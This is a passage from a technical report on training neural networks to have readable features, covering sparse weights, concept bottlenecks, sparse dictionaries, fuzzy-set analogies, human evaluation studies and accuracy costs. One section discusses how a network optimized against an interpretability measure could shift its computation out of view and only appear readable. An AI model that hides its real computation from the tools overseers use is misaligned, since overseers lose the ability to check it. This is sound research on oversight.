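The study's abstract gives 12 to 31% for sparse models, which matches none of these columns. The ICML conference version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, uses the figures for new text, which are 17 to 35% for sparse models and 5 to 9% for dense ones. The last column is the most reliable, because much of the dense models' apparent success depended on which text the researchers tested. In that column, the sparse story model's rate is about six times that of its dense counterpart. The absolute rates are less reliable, since they changed by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, although the order of the four models stayed the same.

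Part of the gap exists because individual weights matter more in sparse models. About a quarter of the sparse models' most influential weights passed the strictest test, while the dense models had hardly any weights that influential. A weight in a dense model may therefore fail the test because its effect is too small to measure, even if it has a clear role.

Even in the better sparse model, 85% of the nonzero weights failed the strictest test. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say that the great majority of parameters have an explanation if you count the zeros. That is true but not very informative, because a network with no connections would be perfectly readable by that measure.

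Some weights probably failed because the rules are too simple. Most rules use only the current token or its neighbour. For one weight in the quote-closing circuit, the best rule that used only the current token scored −0.98, because you can't tell from a quotation mark alone whether it opens or closes a string. A rule that could also use the previous eight tokens scored 0.83.

Where the rules work, they can reveal details that a label for the whole unit omits. One unit in the sparse story model seems to detect verbs of speech. Of its 20 most influential input weights, six raise its activation on words such as "said" and "whispered", three lower it on verbs of thinking such as "believed", and seven respond to commas and full stops. Not all 20 rules passed the test, and a rule describes only when a weight matters, not what the network does with the result.

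## Distinguishability and coverage applied to network features

Fuzzy modellers explicitly require readable sets to differ from one another, cover every value and be few in number. The other families of constraint impose similar requirements on a network's features, though seldom in those terms. The table compares these requirements. The correspondence is an interpretation, since very little published work connects the two subjects.

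| Rule for fuzzy sets | Concept bottlenecks | Steerling-8B's concept layer | Sparse dictionaries | Sparse weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguishability | Each concept has its own labels | Penalty on correlation between named and unnamed groups | Ceiling on overlap between directions in the ParityTransformer, none in a standard SAE | No rule |
| Coverage | No rule, so missing information leaks in or goes to unnamed units | Unnamed concepts and a residual | Low reconstruction error or low prediction loss | Low prediction loss only |
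| Moderate number of sets | Length of the concept list | At most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts active at each position | Limit or penalty on active features | Limit on connections |
| Source of the names | Labels, before training | Labels for a quarter of the concepts | Inspection, after training | Inspection, after training |

Distinguishability changes the most when applied to network features. Overlap between "cold" and "warm" means that some temperatures fit both words, whereas overlap between two directions describes how a layer stores two features. Features at right angles can still be active on exactly the same inputs, in which case a person would see one feature with two names. Conversely, two rare features can lie in opposite directions along a single dimension and remain easy to tell apart. Shi and colleagues note that as such features become rarer, a ReLU decoder recovers nearly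 all the variance of both, while every linear decoder misses at least half of each.

A closer counterpart to fuzzy overlap would be how often two features are active together. Of the constraints in the table, only Steerling-8B's independence loss depends on how features vary together across inputs. That loss compares two whole groups of features, so two unnamed concepts can still duplicate each other.

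Coverage is a weaker requirement for network features than for fuzzy partitions. A fuzzy partition has to describe every value to at least a set degree, but reconstruction error is an average, so a dictionary can have a low error and still describe a few inputs very badly. A residual channel covers everything by definition, but it works like an extra fuzzy set called "everything else", which satisfies the coverage formula without giving a reader any information.

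Fuzzy modellers limit the total number of sets for each variable, whereas sparse dictionaries limit only how many features are active at once, out of a list that may exceed 100,000. The limit on active features is closer to the fuzzy criterion that few rules should fire together, though 48 active features are still far too many to remember at once.

### The smallest possible overlap

For directions of length 1, geometry sets a floor on distinguishability. If m directions share d dimensions and m is greater than d, the Welch bound states that

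largest |wᵢ·wⱼ| ≥ √((m − d) / (d(m − 1))).

*Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) gives a short derivation. The inner products of the m directions form an m × m matrix. Its diagonal entries are 1, so its eigenvalues add up to m. At most d of them are nonzero, because the directions occupy only d dimensions, so the sum of their squares is at least m²/d. That sum also equals the sum of the squared entries. Subtracting the m ones on the diagonal and dividing by the number of remaining entries, m(m − 1), shows that the average squared overlap is at least (m − d)/(d(m − 1)). The largest squared overlap must be at least as large as this average.

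With three directions in two dimensions, the bound is √(1/(2 × 2)), or 0.5. The 120-degree arrangement from the first section reaches it, since every pair has an inner product of −0.5. So no arrangement of three directions in a plane can have a smaller worst overlap.

Complete separation is therefore impossible once features outnumber dimensions. Fuzzy sets on a line face no such limit, since narrow enough sets never overlap.

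However, the floor is low in a wide layer. It is 0.015 for Steerling-8B's 134,928 concepts in 4,096 dimensions. It is 0.022 for 4 million directions in 2,048 dimensions, so the ParityTransformer's guaranteed ceiling of 0.045 is only about twice the floor. Adding features hardly raises the floor, which never exceeds 1/√d.

The bound doesn't determine which pair will overlap or how much harm the overlap will do. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) finds that equal angles are not the best arrangement when some features are more common than others. In its toy models, the most important features end up nearly at right angles, and the less important ones overlap more. A uniform ceiling rules out these larger overlaps, even where they would do little harm.

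The layer width needed to recover features also depends on how many are active at once. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear map that can read back every combination of active features needs a layer whose width grows almost with the square of that number. Slower methods that search for the sparsest explanation need a width roughly proportional to it.

### Distinct, complete and still nameless

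A layer's own units perfectly satisfy distinguishability and coverage, the two main rules for fuzzy sets. Their axes are at right angles, so no pair overlaps, and together they reproduce every activation vector without error. Yet many units in ordinary language models are polysemantic. Any rotation of the axes would satisfy both rules equally well, so the rules can't be used to distinguish a readable set of directions from a scrambled one. Limiting the number of active features excludes most rotations but doesn't guarantee that each feature has a single meaning.

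The analogy fails because a hidden layer has no named, ordered axis like temperature, along which a person could label well-separated sets "low", "medium" and "high". A reader who knows that a feature differs from 100,000 others still doesn't know what it represents, so its name has to come from labels or later inspection.

The argument above is this report's own analysis, but Barbiero and colleagues make part of it. They write that softmax linear units and sparse weights constrain how a model computes but not what its components mean. Researchers who discover features without labels must then match them to human concepts, and repeat the work for each new version of the model.

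Barbiero and colleagues also define meaning through order. A model's "size" agrees with a person's if the model's activation rises whenever the person judges that a change has made an object larger. In one test, they made copies of a handwritten digit in steadily deeper red and had three vision-language models compare the copies in pairs. The models disagreed in most cases, and two of them sometimes gave a different answer when the images swapped places.

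The researchers then took the model with the most errors and made a series of example images sorted by redness. They gave each test image the rank of the example nearest to it in the model's internal representation, and this ranked the test images perfectly. The model already contained the information, and the researchers supplied the ordered scale that made it readable. Sorting examples by redness is easy, but no one would know how to sort them for a feature nobody has named.

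### Fuzzy sets on deep features

Recent neuro-fuzzy work still builds the old constraints into training. *Alternating Bi-Objective Optimization for Explainable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems* (2026) describes a loss with differentiable terms for coverage and distinguishability. *KANFIS* (2026) penalises rules that converge on the same region of the data and aims for two or three conditions per rule. Both systems are still fuzzy models, whose conditions refer to inputs people already understand.

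The closest link to deep features comes from Vasilakakis and Iakovidis (2026), in *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules*, who study images from inside the digestive tract. A trained vision transformer, which they leave unchanged, turns each image into 196 patches with 384 activations each. They cluster the patches of each class and keep 5 to 15 typical ones as prototypes. The similarity of a patch f to prototype pₖ is

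sₖ = 1 − ‖f − pₖ‖ / (‖f − p₁‖ + … + ‖f − p_K‖),

rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They divide this scale into triangular fuzzy sets called "low", "medium" and "high", and build rules from them.

The method adds the missing axis, which is similarity to a prototype. Similarity has an order and a natural top and bottom, so "high" is a sensible label. The prototype still has no name, so a reader has to look at the patch it came from. That patch may mislead, because in the classification tasks every patch of an abnormal image counts as abnormal, including those that show healthy tissue.

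On one dataset, the rules scored an AUC of about 0.99. On another, they came within a few points of trained classifiers that used the same activations, but only when the transformer had been trained on endoscopy images. Because the rules didn't constrain the transformer's training, these results show that fuzzy labels can describe deep features but don't show whether fuzzy rules can shape them.

### Coherence between samples and features

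*Learning Coherent Representations* (Gaukstad, Vaupel and colleagues, 2026) adds a coverage rule to the training loss. The rule requires every sample to have at least one feature that describes it well, and every feature to be needed for at least one sample.

They arrange a layer's activations, which must not be negative, in a matrix M with a row rᵢ for each sample and a column cⱼ for each feature. Squared activations serve as weights:

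Wᵢⱼ = Mᵢⱼ² / (sum of squares in row i),

Vⱼᵢ = Mᵢⱼ² / (sum of squares in column j).

The typical sample for feature j is the weighted average ψ(cⱼ) = Σᵢ Vⱼᵢrᵢ. Two quantities then measure locality and covering:

- locality of feature j = Σᵢ Vⱼᵢ‖rᵢ − ψ(cⱼ)‖², which is small if the samples that activate the feature resemble one another;
- covering of sample i = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ‖rᵢ − ψ(cⱼ)‖², which is small if the features active on the sample usually respond to samples like it.

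Two more formulas swap the roles of samples and features. A matrix is ε-coherent if all four quantities are at most ε for every row and column. The loss divides distances by their average, ignores values below 0.1, and penalises the 15 worst rows and columns. Because it penalises the worst cases, it is closer to fuzzy coverage than an average reconstruction error is.

A feature might respond equally to two texts, one about cats and one about contracts, that are the average distance apart. Each text is half that distance from their midpoint, so the locality is 0.5² = 0.25, and the loss penalises the feature. A sparsity penalty would be low because the feature is rarely active.

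Gaukstad and colleagues tested the loss on autoencoders with 256 features, trained to reproduce images of handwritten digits at 72 angles. They called a feature tuned if its activation concentrated around one angle. In the test with two digits, they also counted features with more than three-quarters of their activation on one digit.

| Images | Added to the loss | Tuned to an angle | Mostly one digit | Reconstruction error |
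|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated 6s | Nothing | 44% | – | 0.012 |
| Rotated 6s | L1 penalty | 63% | – | 0.010 |
| Rotated 6s | Coherence | 100% | – | 0.011 |
| Rotated 3s and 7s | Nothing | 20% | 6% | 0.009 |
| Rotated 3s and 7s | L1 penalty | 35% | 9% | 0.008 |
| Rotated 3s and 7s | Coherence | 26% | 45% | 0.009 |
| Rotated 3s and 7s | Both | 99% | 92% | 0.014 |

With one digit, the features formed a circle that matched the angles of the images. Here coherence recovered an ordered axis, and someone who knew that the images differed by rotation could label every feature with an angle.

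With two digits, the outcome depended on the random start. Some networks kept the 3s and 7s apart, while others merged them into one circle, losing the distinction between the digits. Both solutions were coherent, so the rule doesn't determine which features a network forms. A stronger L1 penalty made the network separate the digits reliably, but the error rose by about half. The L1 penalty alone, at half that strength, gave an error of 0.012, so it probably accounts for most of the increase.

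They also trained a small language model, with a vocabulary of 2,000 words, and applied the loss to its word embedding, the table that gives each word its 256 starting activations. The model predicted hidden words with 52.4% accuracy, compared with 52.9% for an ordinary version, and each pass through the data took twice as long. Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether the ten words that most activated each feature shared a category. On average, 88 of the 256 features passed. None passed in a version with a non-negative embedding but no coherence loss.

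That is a large improvement for a loss of half a point of accuracy, though a feature's ten top words give little information about its weaker activations. Two-thirds of the features still failed. In one run, eight of the features that passed were labelled "years" and six were labelled "two-digit numbers". A fuzzy modeller would merge features with the same label, but the coherence loss has no term that penalises duplicates.

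The loss also measures resemblance in the network's own activations, so the network can lower it through shortcuts. Gaukstad and colleagues found that the model could do this by splitting the vocabulary into two clusters and pushing them apart, which raises the average distance that the loss divides by. To counter this, they also computed the loss within small neighbourhoods of similar words.

### Mixtures that sum to one

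Wedenborg, Nørskov and colleagues (2026), in *The Polytopal Neural Network*, use a hard constraint instead. They replace a layer's activation vector z with the nearest mixture of K learned vectors called archetypes:

r = s₁a₁ + … + s_K a_K, where every sₖ ≥ 0 and s₁ + … + s_K = 1.

The possible mixtures fill a polytope with archetypes at its corners. The next layer receives only r, so anything that no mixture can describe is lost. Incomplete coverage therefore shows up as lower accuracy, whereas a residual would hide the problem by carrying the missing information forward.

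In an autoencoder with three archetypes (K = 3) for pictures of clothing, the images closest to the archetypes showed tops, trousers and shoes. The autoencoder might then represent a picture as 0.8 tops, 0.1 trousers and 0.1 shoes.

Requiring weights to sum to 1 is the complementarity rule for fuzzy sets. *Building an interpretable fuzzy rule base from data using Orthogonal Least Squares* (2008) imposes this rule and points out that no value can then belong to more than two sets. This limit holds because the sets are ordered along a line. In a polytope with 25 corners, one image can be a mixture of all 25, so the same rule allows a much longer description.

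| Task | Archetypes | Ordinary network | Polytopal network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 25 | 94.6% | 91.7% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 128 | 81.2% | 78.6% |
| Tissue samples (PathMNIST) | 25 | 90.4% | 89.1% |
| Skin lesions (DermaMNIST) | 25 | 78.6% | 77.4% |
| Blood cells (BloodMNIST) | 25 | 98.3% | 98.1% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 3 | 82.3% | 75.7% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 25 | 82.3% | 82.2% |

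The accuracy loss is small when there are enough archetypes, but training takes longer. On CIFAR-10, 100 passes through the data took 4.5 minutes for the ordinary network and 21 minutes for the polytopal network with 25 archetypes, which also starts from a trained ordinary network.

Wedenborg and colleagues prove that each vector has a unique nearest mixture if the archetypes are linearly independent, which is possible only when the number of archetypes, K, is no larger than the dimension, d. Their ImageNet models used at most 256 archetypes in 256 dimensions. Polytopal networks of this kind therefore avoid the range where the Welch bound applies, but they have far fewer features than a sparse dictionary.

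With only 25 archetypes for 100 classes, each class can't have its own archetype, so the classifier has to rely on the exact proportions of archetypes. Like soft concept activations, these proportions can carry information that no archetype's appearance suggests. The archetypes also have no names, and readers interpret them from example images. Removing an image's strongest archetype changed more predictions than removing a random one, which confirms that the network uses its archetypes, but nobody tested whether people could predict when each archetype would be strong.

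### The same rule in the loss and in the architecture

Coherence is a penalty and the polytope is built in. Barbiero and colleagues compared these two approaches directly, using very small networks and rules of their own. One rule required the output to depend on the input only through a concept. With one concept and one output, the violation at any point is

1 − cos²α,

where α is the angle between the directions in which the concept and the output change fastest. It is 0 if the two directions coincide, 0.5 at 45 degrees and 1 at a right angle.

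The experiment compared an ordinary network, the same network with the violation added to its loss as a penalty, and a network whose output could receive only the concept. After about 1,000 passes through the data, the penalty had brought the violation close to zero at the point where it was applied, but elsewhere the output still changed in ways that the concept did not explain. The restriction built into the third network held everywhere.

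The comparison favours the architecture more than it should, because the penalty was applied at only one point, (0.7, 0.8). A penalty at every training example would probably have held over a wider area, but it still couldn't guarantee anything about unfamiliar inputs.

Another test measured how often the networks put pairs in the wrong order after learning to predict scores that stood in for a person's judgements. The ordinary network had the smallest average error but reversed the most pairs. The penalty reduced these reversals, and the built-in rule reduced them further. A good fit to labels therefore doesn't prove that an activation rises and falls with the concept.

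Barbiero and colleagues also trained small language models with 623 concepts on children's stories. A pure bottleneck had more than ten times the perplexity of an ordinary model, which shows how much poor coverage can harm performance. Adding an unrestricted residual closed most of the gap, but changing a concept then had only about a third of its former effect on the next word.

Their own design separates the two parts during training. The concept part F learns from its own prediction error, and the residual part r learns from

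L(sg[F(c)] + r(z), y),

where c stands for the concept activations, z for the hidden state, y for the correct word, and sg means that no gradient flows back into F. The residual can then fill in what the concepts miss without changing how F uses them. A further loss term encourages the whole model to respond to changed concepts as F does.

This model predicted better than the other interpretable ones, and its concepts had about twice as much effect as those in the model with an unrestricted residual. With the residual switched off, perplexity returned to roughly the level of the pure bottleneck, so most of the recovered performance came from the residual, which has no named concepts. This qualifies Barbiero and colleagues' description of such models as matching opaque ones with no compromise on interpretability.

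## Testing whether people can read the features

A feature is readable if a person can describe it briefly and then predict it, so testing readability requires people. Most researchers instead use a measure they can compute without recruiting anyone. Each family of constraint has its own usual measure, and each measure can give a good score to features that people would misread.

| Family | Usual measure | What a good score can miss |
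|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy sets | Overlap index | Sets that don't match the reader's idea of "warm" |
| Concept bottlenecks | Concept accuracy | Activations that also carry other information |
| Steerling-8B's concept layer | A language model's rating of each concept's name | Concepts that are active in the wrong passages |
| Sparse dictionaries | Number of active features | Features with several unrelated meanings |
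| Sparse weights | Size of the smallest circuit | Circuits that the full network doesn't use |

Fuzzy modellers checked their interpretability measures against people's judgments fairly early. Alonso and Magdalena (2009) ran a web poll to evaluate the most widely used indexes and collected "a huge diversity of answers". *Combining users preferences and quality criteria into a new index*, which builds on that poll, concludes that a person's background strongly affects how interpretable a model seems, and proposes an index that designers can adapt to the user. *From knowledge-based to data-driven modeling of fuzzy rule-based systems* (2017) notes that researchers rarely discuss what users will see. Users who see the curves that define the words may be overloaded with technical detail, but users who see only the words may not know what "warm" means after tuning.

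Four tasks come closer to testing readability: naming a feature from examples, predicting when it is active, predicting the network's output from its features, and using the features to correct a mistake.

### Naming a feature

A language model named most of Steerling-8B's concepts, and such a model can write a fluent name for a meaningless group of tags. To check for this, the Guide Labs team, which built the model, made a list of typical words for each of 100 concepts, sampled across subject areas. The team ranked words by lift, which compares a word's probability in passages labelled with concept c to its probability in all passages:

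lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w).

If "goalkeeper" has a probability of 0.1% in football passages and 0.001% overall, its lift is 100.

Nine people saw only these lists. They wrote a name for each list and rated from 1 to 5 how clearly its words formed a recognisable concept. They found the words recognisable in 55% of the 303 responses, borderline in 27% and noisy in 17%. They were unanimous about whether the words were coherent for only 53% of the concepts.

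In a second phase, eight people rated how well names fitted the lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing who or what had written each name. The language model's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by people in the first phase averaged 3.50. Among the wrong names included as controls, those of other concepts with similar embeddings averaged 2.72, and those of neighbouring concepts in a library classification averaged 2.08.

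The language model's lead over people is less surprising given that it had named each group from 50 to 100 representative tags, whereas people had only the word list and, for technical subjects, perhaps little knowledge of the field. Still, participants rated near misses low, so they were not approving every plausible phrase, and the study is good evidence that the names usually make sense.

However, the study tests the list of concepts, not the model. The words came from labelled text, and no participant saw Steerling-8B's activations or tried to predict when a concept would be active or what the model would write. The Guide Labs team also uses the study to support its automatic measure of concept alignment, but participants compared names with words from labelled passages, while the automatic judge compares names with the tokens that a concept's direction promotes. The study did not check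 the judge's ratings against people's, and the judge is the same language model that wrote the names.

### Predicting when a feature is active

One way to test a feature's description is to have people look at the inputs that activate the feature most strongly and say whether the description fits them. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) calls this perhaps the most common test. The test can't detect when a feature's weaker activations mean something else, or when the feature stays inactive on inputs that fit the description.

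Suppose a feature called "football" is active on 1,000 texts, and 500 of them, including the ten that activate it most strongly, are about football. Another 1,500 football texts don't activate it. The feature gets a perfect score if it is tested only on its top ten texts. Its intersection over union, a measure fuzzy modellers use to compare two sets, is 0.2, because 500 texts are in both sets and 2,500 are in at least one.

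In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate how well a description fits a unit's activations across all inputs. This needs more ratings, and crowd workers make mistakes, so the researchers also developed a Bayesian way to combine ratings that reaches the same accuracy with about a fifth as many.

*Explanations that Transfer* (2026), which applies sparse autoencoders to medical text retrieval, most directly tests whether people can predict when a feature activates. Five medical experts read a feature's description and a passage, then rated from 1 to 4 how likely the passage was to activate the feature. Their averaged ratings were right for 27 of 30 passages, and all three errors were missed activations.

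This shows that people can sometimes do what the definition of a readable feature requires. But the researchers drew the 30 features from the 60 with the highest automatic scores, so the result is weak evidence about a typical feature. Averaging across five experts also hides individual errors.

Half the passages activated their feature, which makes the task easier than ordinary use. Suppose a feature is active on one passage in 1,000, and a reader correctly identifies 80% of those passages but wrongly picks 1% of the others. Then only about 7% of the passages she picks will activate the feature. Fifteen inactive passages are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 1%.

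### Language models as judges

A large dictionary has too many features for people to test, so researchers often use a language model instead. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) gives GPT-5.6-Terra a feature's explanation and has it predict which of two images activates the feature more. Each evaluation covers 1,000 features and 5,000 pairs of images. The scores don't describe the whole dictionary, because the paper first excludes features that are active on too many images or almost none, and features that respond mainly to backgrounds.

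Automatic scores can agree well with human judgments. *From Input to Output* (2026) used an automatic score and two human annotators to judge whether interpretations of 40 features were good enough. The score matched one annotator's judgments on 38 features and the other's on 37, and the annotators agreed with each other on 37. However, the annotators rated plausibility, and a plausible interpretation can still predict activations badly.

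Even a judge that rates each feature correctly can give a misleading picture of the network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) fitted sparse autoencoders to language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They then replaced the models' weights with random numbers and fitted new autoencoders. A language model described each feature, then used the description to judge whether the tokens marked in a text had activated that feature.

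The scores for the trained and randomised versions of the largest model overlapped. The gap between the two versions was wider for small models. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave a word a new random embedding each time it appeared.

The probable reason is that a random network still responds to the same word in similar ways, so an autoencoder can find a feature that is active only on "dog". The description "the word 'dog'" is then accurate and easy to use, but reflects nothing the network has learned. Heap and colleagues measured how narrow the features were. If p_t is the share of a feature's activation that falls on token t, its entropy is

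H = −Σ p_t log₂ p_t.

A feature active on one token has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if features became more abstract. Randomised models generally had lower entropy, and their features did not become more complex in later layers. A high score from a judge therefore means more when the same architecture scores much lower with random weights. Comparing against random weights would also be useful for networks trained under a constraint.

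Artificial data allow a stricter check, because researchers know which features they put in. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiment, the TopK autoencoder design recovered 43% of the features, while three other designs recovered only 7 to 9%. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the other designs almost none. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's hard limit on the number of active features for each input leaves training less room to find alternative descriptions. This result is encouraging for hard constraints, but activations in a real language model may not be simple sums of independent features.

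### Predicting the network's output

A person may understand each feature and still not know what the network will do with them. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry tested this on image classifiers in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021). They kept a trained network's features but replaced its last layer with one that used only 20 to 30 features per class instead of 2,048. Participants saw pictures illustrating five features for an unnamed class, with each feature's weight. They then chose which of three photographs the network would rate most likely to belong to that class.

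Participants chose correctly 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the ordinary one; guessing would give 33%. Both layers used the same underlying features, so the improvement came from fewer connections. Five features also account for much more of a decision based on 20 features than of one based on 2,048. This is good evidence that sparse connections help people, but it covers only the last layer, and participants still got more than a third of the answers wrong.

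Showing people how a model works can also make them worse at catching its errors. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated flat prices with help from a simple linear model. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two or eight properties of the flat, such as its floor area and number of bathrooms, but made the same predictions in every condition.

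People predicted the model's output best when they could see a formula that used two properties of a flat, but they did not follow its good predictions more closely. In the first experiment, people who saw a formula were also less likely to correct the model when it overpriced unusual flats, such as those with more bathrooms than bedrooms. This difference almost disappeared in a later experiment when a message pointed out the odd layout, which suggests that the formula had distracted people from the flat. In a later analysis of the data, people who saw the formula with eight properties were the worst at predicting the model's output, even though every property had a familiar name.

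### Correcting a mistake

Concept bottlenecks let people change an activation and see the new answer. Koh and colleagues simulated people correcting activations by using the true concept values, which assumes that a person notices every error and knows the right value.

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested these models with 705 people. One group sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent, and the other sorted photographs of sparrows into two species. Each model used six concepts and correctly classified 80% of the items shown.

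| Help from the model | Emails: correct answers | Sparrows: correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that people can change | 83% | 83% |

Seeing the concepts added only 2 to 4 percentage points to the benefit of seeing the label, which was not statistically significant. Concepts did help people resist some errors. When the email model was wrong, people answered correctly 68% of the time with visible concepts, compared with 55% with the label alone.

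People corrected far fewer concepts than the simulations assume. They changed 22% of the incorrect concepts for emails and 33% for sparrows, along with 9% and 5% of the correct ones. About a third of those who could change concepts never did. In the sparrow task, those who changed concepts reached 86% accuracy, significantly above the 79% for the label alone. They may simply have been more attentive, although leaving out the inactive participants made no such difference in the email task. Bogani and colleagues suggest that bottlenecks help most when people find the task difficult but can easily check the concepts.

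Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) studied 12 people with expertise in dermatology and 104 Blackjack players in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*. In the dermatology group, those who changed concepts were right 78.6% of the time and those who didn't were right 78.0% of the time, a difference far too small to be meaningful in a group of 12. Blackjack players were more accurate when they saw concepts than when they saw only the suggested move, but being able to change the concepts did not significantly improve their accuracy further.

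People's changes often made the concept values more accurate but not the model's answers. Furby and colleagues think the models weighted the concepts differently than people did. Leakage could have the same effect.

There is less evidence of this kind for sparse features. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), five doctoral students who already knew about such features tried a tool for exploring a classifier. The study tested the tool's usability, so it can't show whether the features help people find errors they would otherwise miss.

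### Does training for readability defeat itself?

All these tests become less reliable if training has used the measure they rely on. If the loss rewards a readability score, a network can improve the score by forming readable features, but the loss equally rewards features that merely score well while the computation behind the network's predictions moves to a part that the score doesn't cover.

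Critics of this kind of training are usually thinking of a detector of unwanted thoughts. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes a warning from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." A forum poster applied the objection to concept labels when writing about Guide Labs' release of Steerling-8B, worrying that the model could look interpretable even if its concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. A commenter discussing *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals* made the related point that interpretability tools should be kept out of training, like a held-out test set, so that they can provide an independent check.

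The reply is that a structural constraint fixes the path a prediction must take, so the computation can't move elsewhere. The loss can still measure only prediction, so the network isn't rewarded for looking readable. Barbiero and colleagues found that built-in rules have this advantage over penalties. The reply is weaker if the constraint leaves some paths uncovered or if the loss also contains a readability term.

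It works best for sparse weights imposed by projection. The limit on nonzero weights applies to almost every connection, regardless of its function, and the loss measures only prediction, so training doesn't reward a network for making a circuit look simple to a researcher. The unfaithful circuits described earlier came from the search for small circuits after training, which is a separate problem. The limit still doesn't ensure that each unit has one meaning.

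For a built-in sparse dictionary, the reply applies only to the parts of the network that must use the dictionary, which in the ParityTransformer are the MLPs but not attention. The version that Mack and colleagues compared with sparse autoencoders also had a loss term that encouraged selective features, so it was not trained on prediction alone. A structural rule can also fail when the next step undoes it, as the normalisation after softmax linear units did.

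A concept bottleneck makes the network's predictions pass through a fixed set of activations, but it also trains those activations to match human labels. With independent training, the reply largely holds, because the task loss never reaches the concept predictor and so can't push extra information into the activations. With joint training, the task loss does reach the concept predictor, and extra information leaks into the activations, as the objection predicts. Rounding the activations limits how much information can leak, but the task loss still favors leakage.

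The reply holds only in part for Steerling-8B. The forum post was too pessimistic about causation, since each concept makes an exact contribution to a token's score. But information can also reach the output through the residual and the unnamed concepts, and the concept loss rewards agreement with labels. The Guide Labs team distinguishes causal faithfulness, which is about a variable's effect on the output, from semantic faithfulness, which is about whether the variable's description is accurate. In the team's example, a variable called "sports" also carries information about gender, so its name is incomplete even when its effect is calculated correctly. The architecture guarantees that calculation, but checking the name requires further tests.

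The reply doesn't apply to penalties on overlap or incoherence, because these penalties put a readability measure directly into the loss. This matters little in a small fuzzy model, where people can inspect every rule and there is no hidden layer for the computation to move to. In a deep network, a better score on the measure used in training is weak evidence of readability, so researchers need a different test.

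Models with structural constraints still need independent tests. Researchers who try many designs and keep the one with the best score are selecting for that score, though much less strongly than gradient descent would. Predictions by people who had no part in training or choosing the model would be a better check, especially on features and inputs picked at random.

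## What the constraints cost in accuracy and compute

Researchers disagree about whether readable models must be less accurate than opaque ones. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin calls this trade-off a myth. She argues that simple and complicated models often perform about equally well on structured data, meaning tables whose columns are already meaningful, such as age or blood pressure. In one of her examples, a few if-then rules about age, sex and earlier offences predict whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses more than a hundred pieces of information.

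### The set of near-optimal models

Rudin also gives a general reason to expect that readable models exist. Let f\* be the best model in some class, and let ε be a loss too small to matter. The near-optimal models are

{f : L(f) ≤ L(f\*) + ε}.

The Rashomon set is the set of models whose accuracy on a given dataset is close to that of the best model. If the set is large, it probably contains a readable model.

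The claim that a large set of accurate models probably contains a readable one assumes that accurate models are as likely to be readable as any others. Under that assumption, if one model in a million is readable and the set contains ten million different models, the chance that at least one is readable is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^(10⁷), or more than 99.99%. But if accuracy requires detail that no readable model can express, the set can be enormous and still contain no readable model.

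For neural networks, the set is also large because rotating a layer and undoing the rotation in the next gives infinitely many versions of the same function. Having many such versions is not evidence that any of them is readable.

Even if a readable model exists, training may not find it. In the example above, a method that picked a near-optimal model at random would have a one-in-a-million chance of picking a readable one. A training constraint improves the odds by restricting the search to models of a certain form. According to Madsen and colleagues, two training runs with their concept layer produce different weights but the same list of concepts and the same method of computing their contributions. However, there may be no model of the required form within ε of the best.

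Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts with Noise*, show that noisier datasets tend to have a larger share of near-optimal models. This helps explain Rudin's example, since nobody can predict rearrest very well and a simple model therefore loses little accuracy. With text, by contrast, much of what a language model can still learn consists of rare facts and patterns. Each lowers the loss slightly, so a model that leaves out enough of them is no longer near-optimal. Images add another difficulty, because even a short rule about pixels isn't readable.

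Comparisons across datasets are consistent with this. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) tested seven kinds of additive model, which sum a separate curve for each input, against seven common machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets and found no strict trade-off. The researchers judged readability by inspecting the models' plots themselves, so the study is better evidence about accuracy than about whether other people can use the curves. *Demystifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Atrey, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) predicted ratings from the text of reviews and found that performance generally improved as interpretability fell, with exceptions. That is only one task, but it suggests that Rudin's argument shouldn't be extended from tables to text without further evidence.

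### From a loss gap to a compute multiple

The studies in the earlier sections measure the drawbacks of constraints in terms of accuracy, loss, training time or equivalent model size. Language model studies often use the compute multiple, which is how many times as much training compute a constrained model needs to match an unconstrained model's performance.

Suppose loss falls with compute C as

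L = kC^(−a),

where k is a constant. If a constrained model's loss is r times as high at the same budget, multiplying its compute by m lowers that loss by a factor of m^a. The models match when m^a = r, so

m = r^(1/a).

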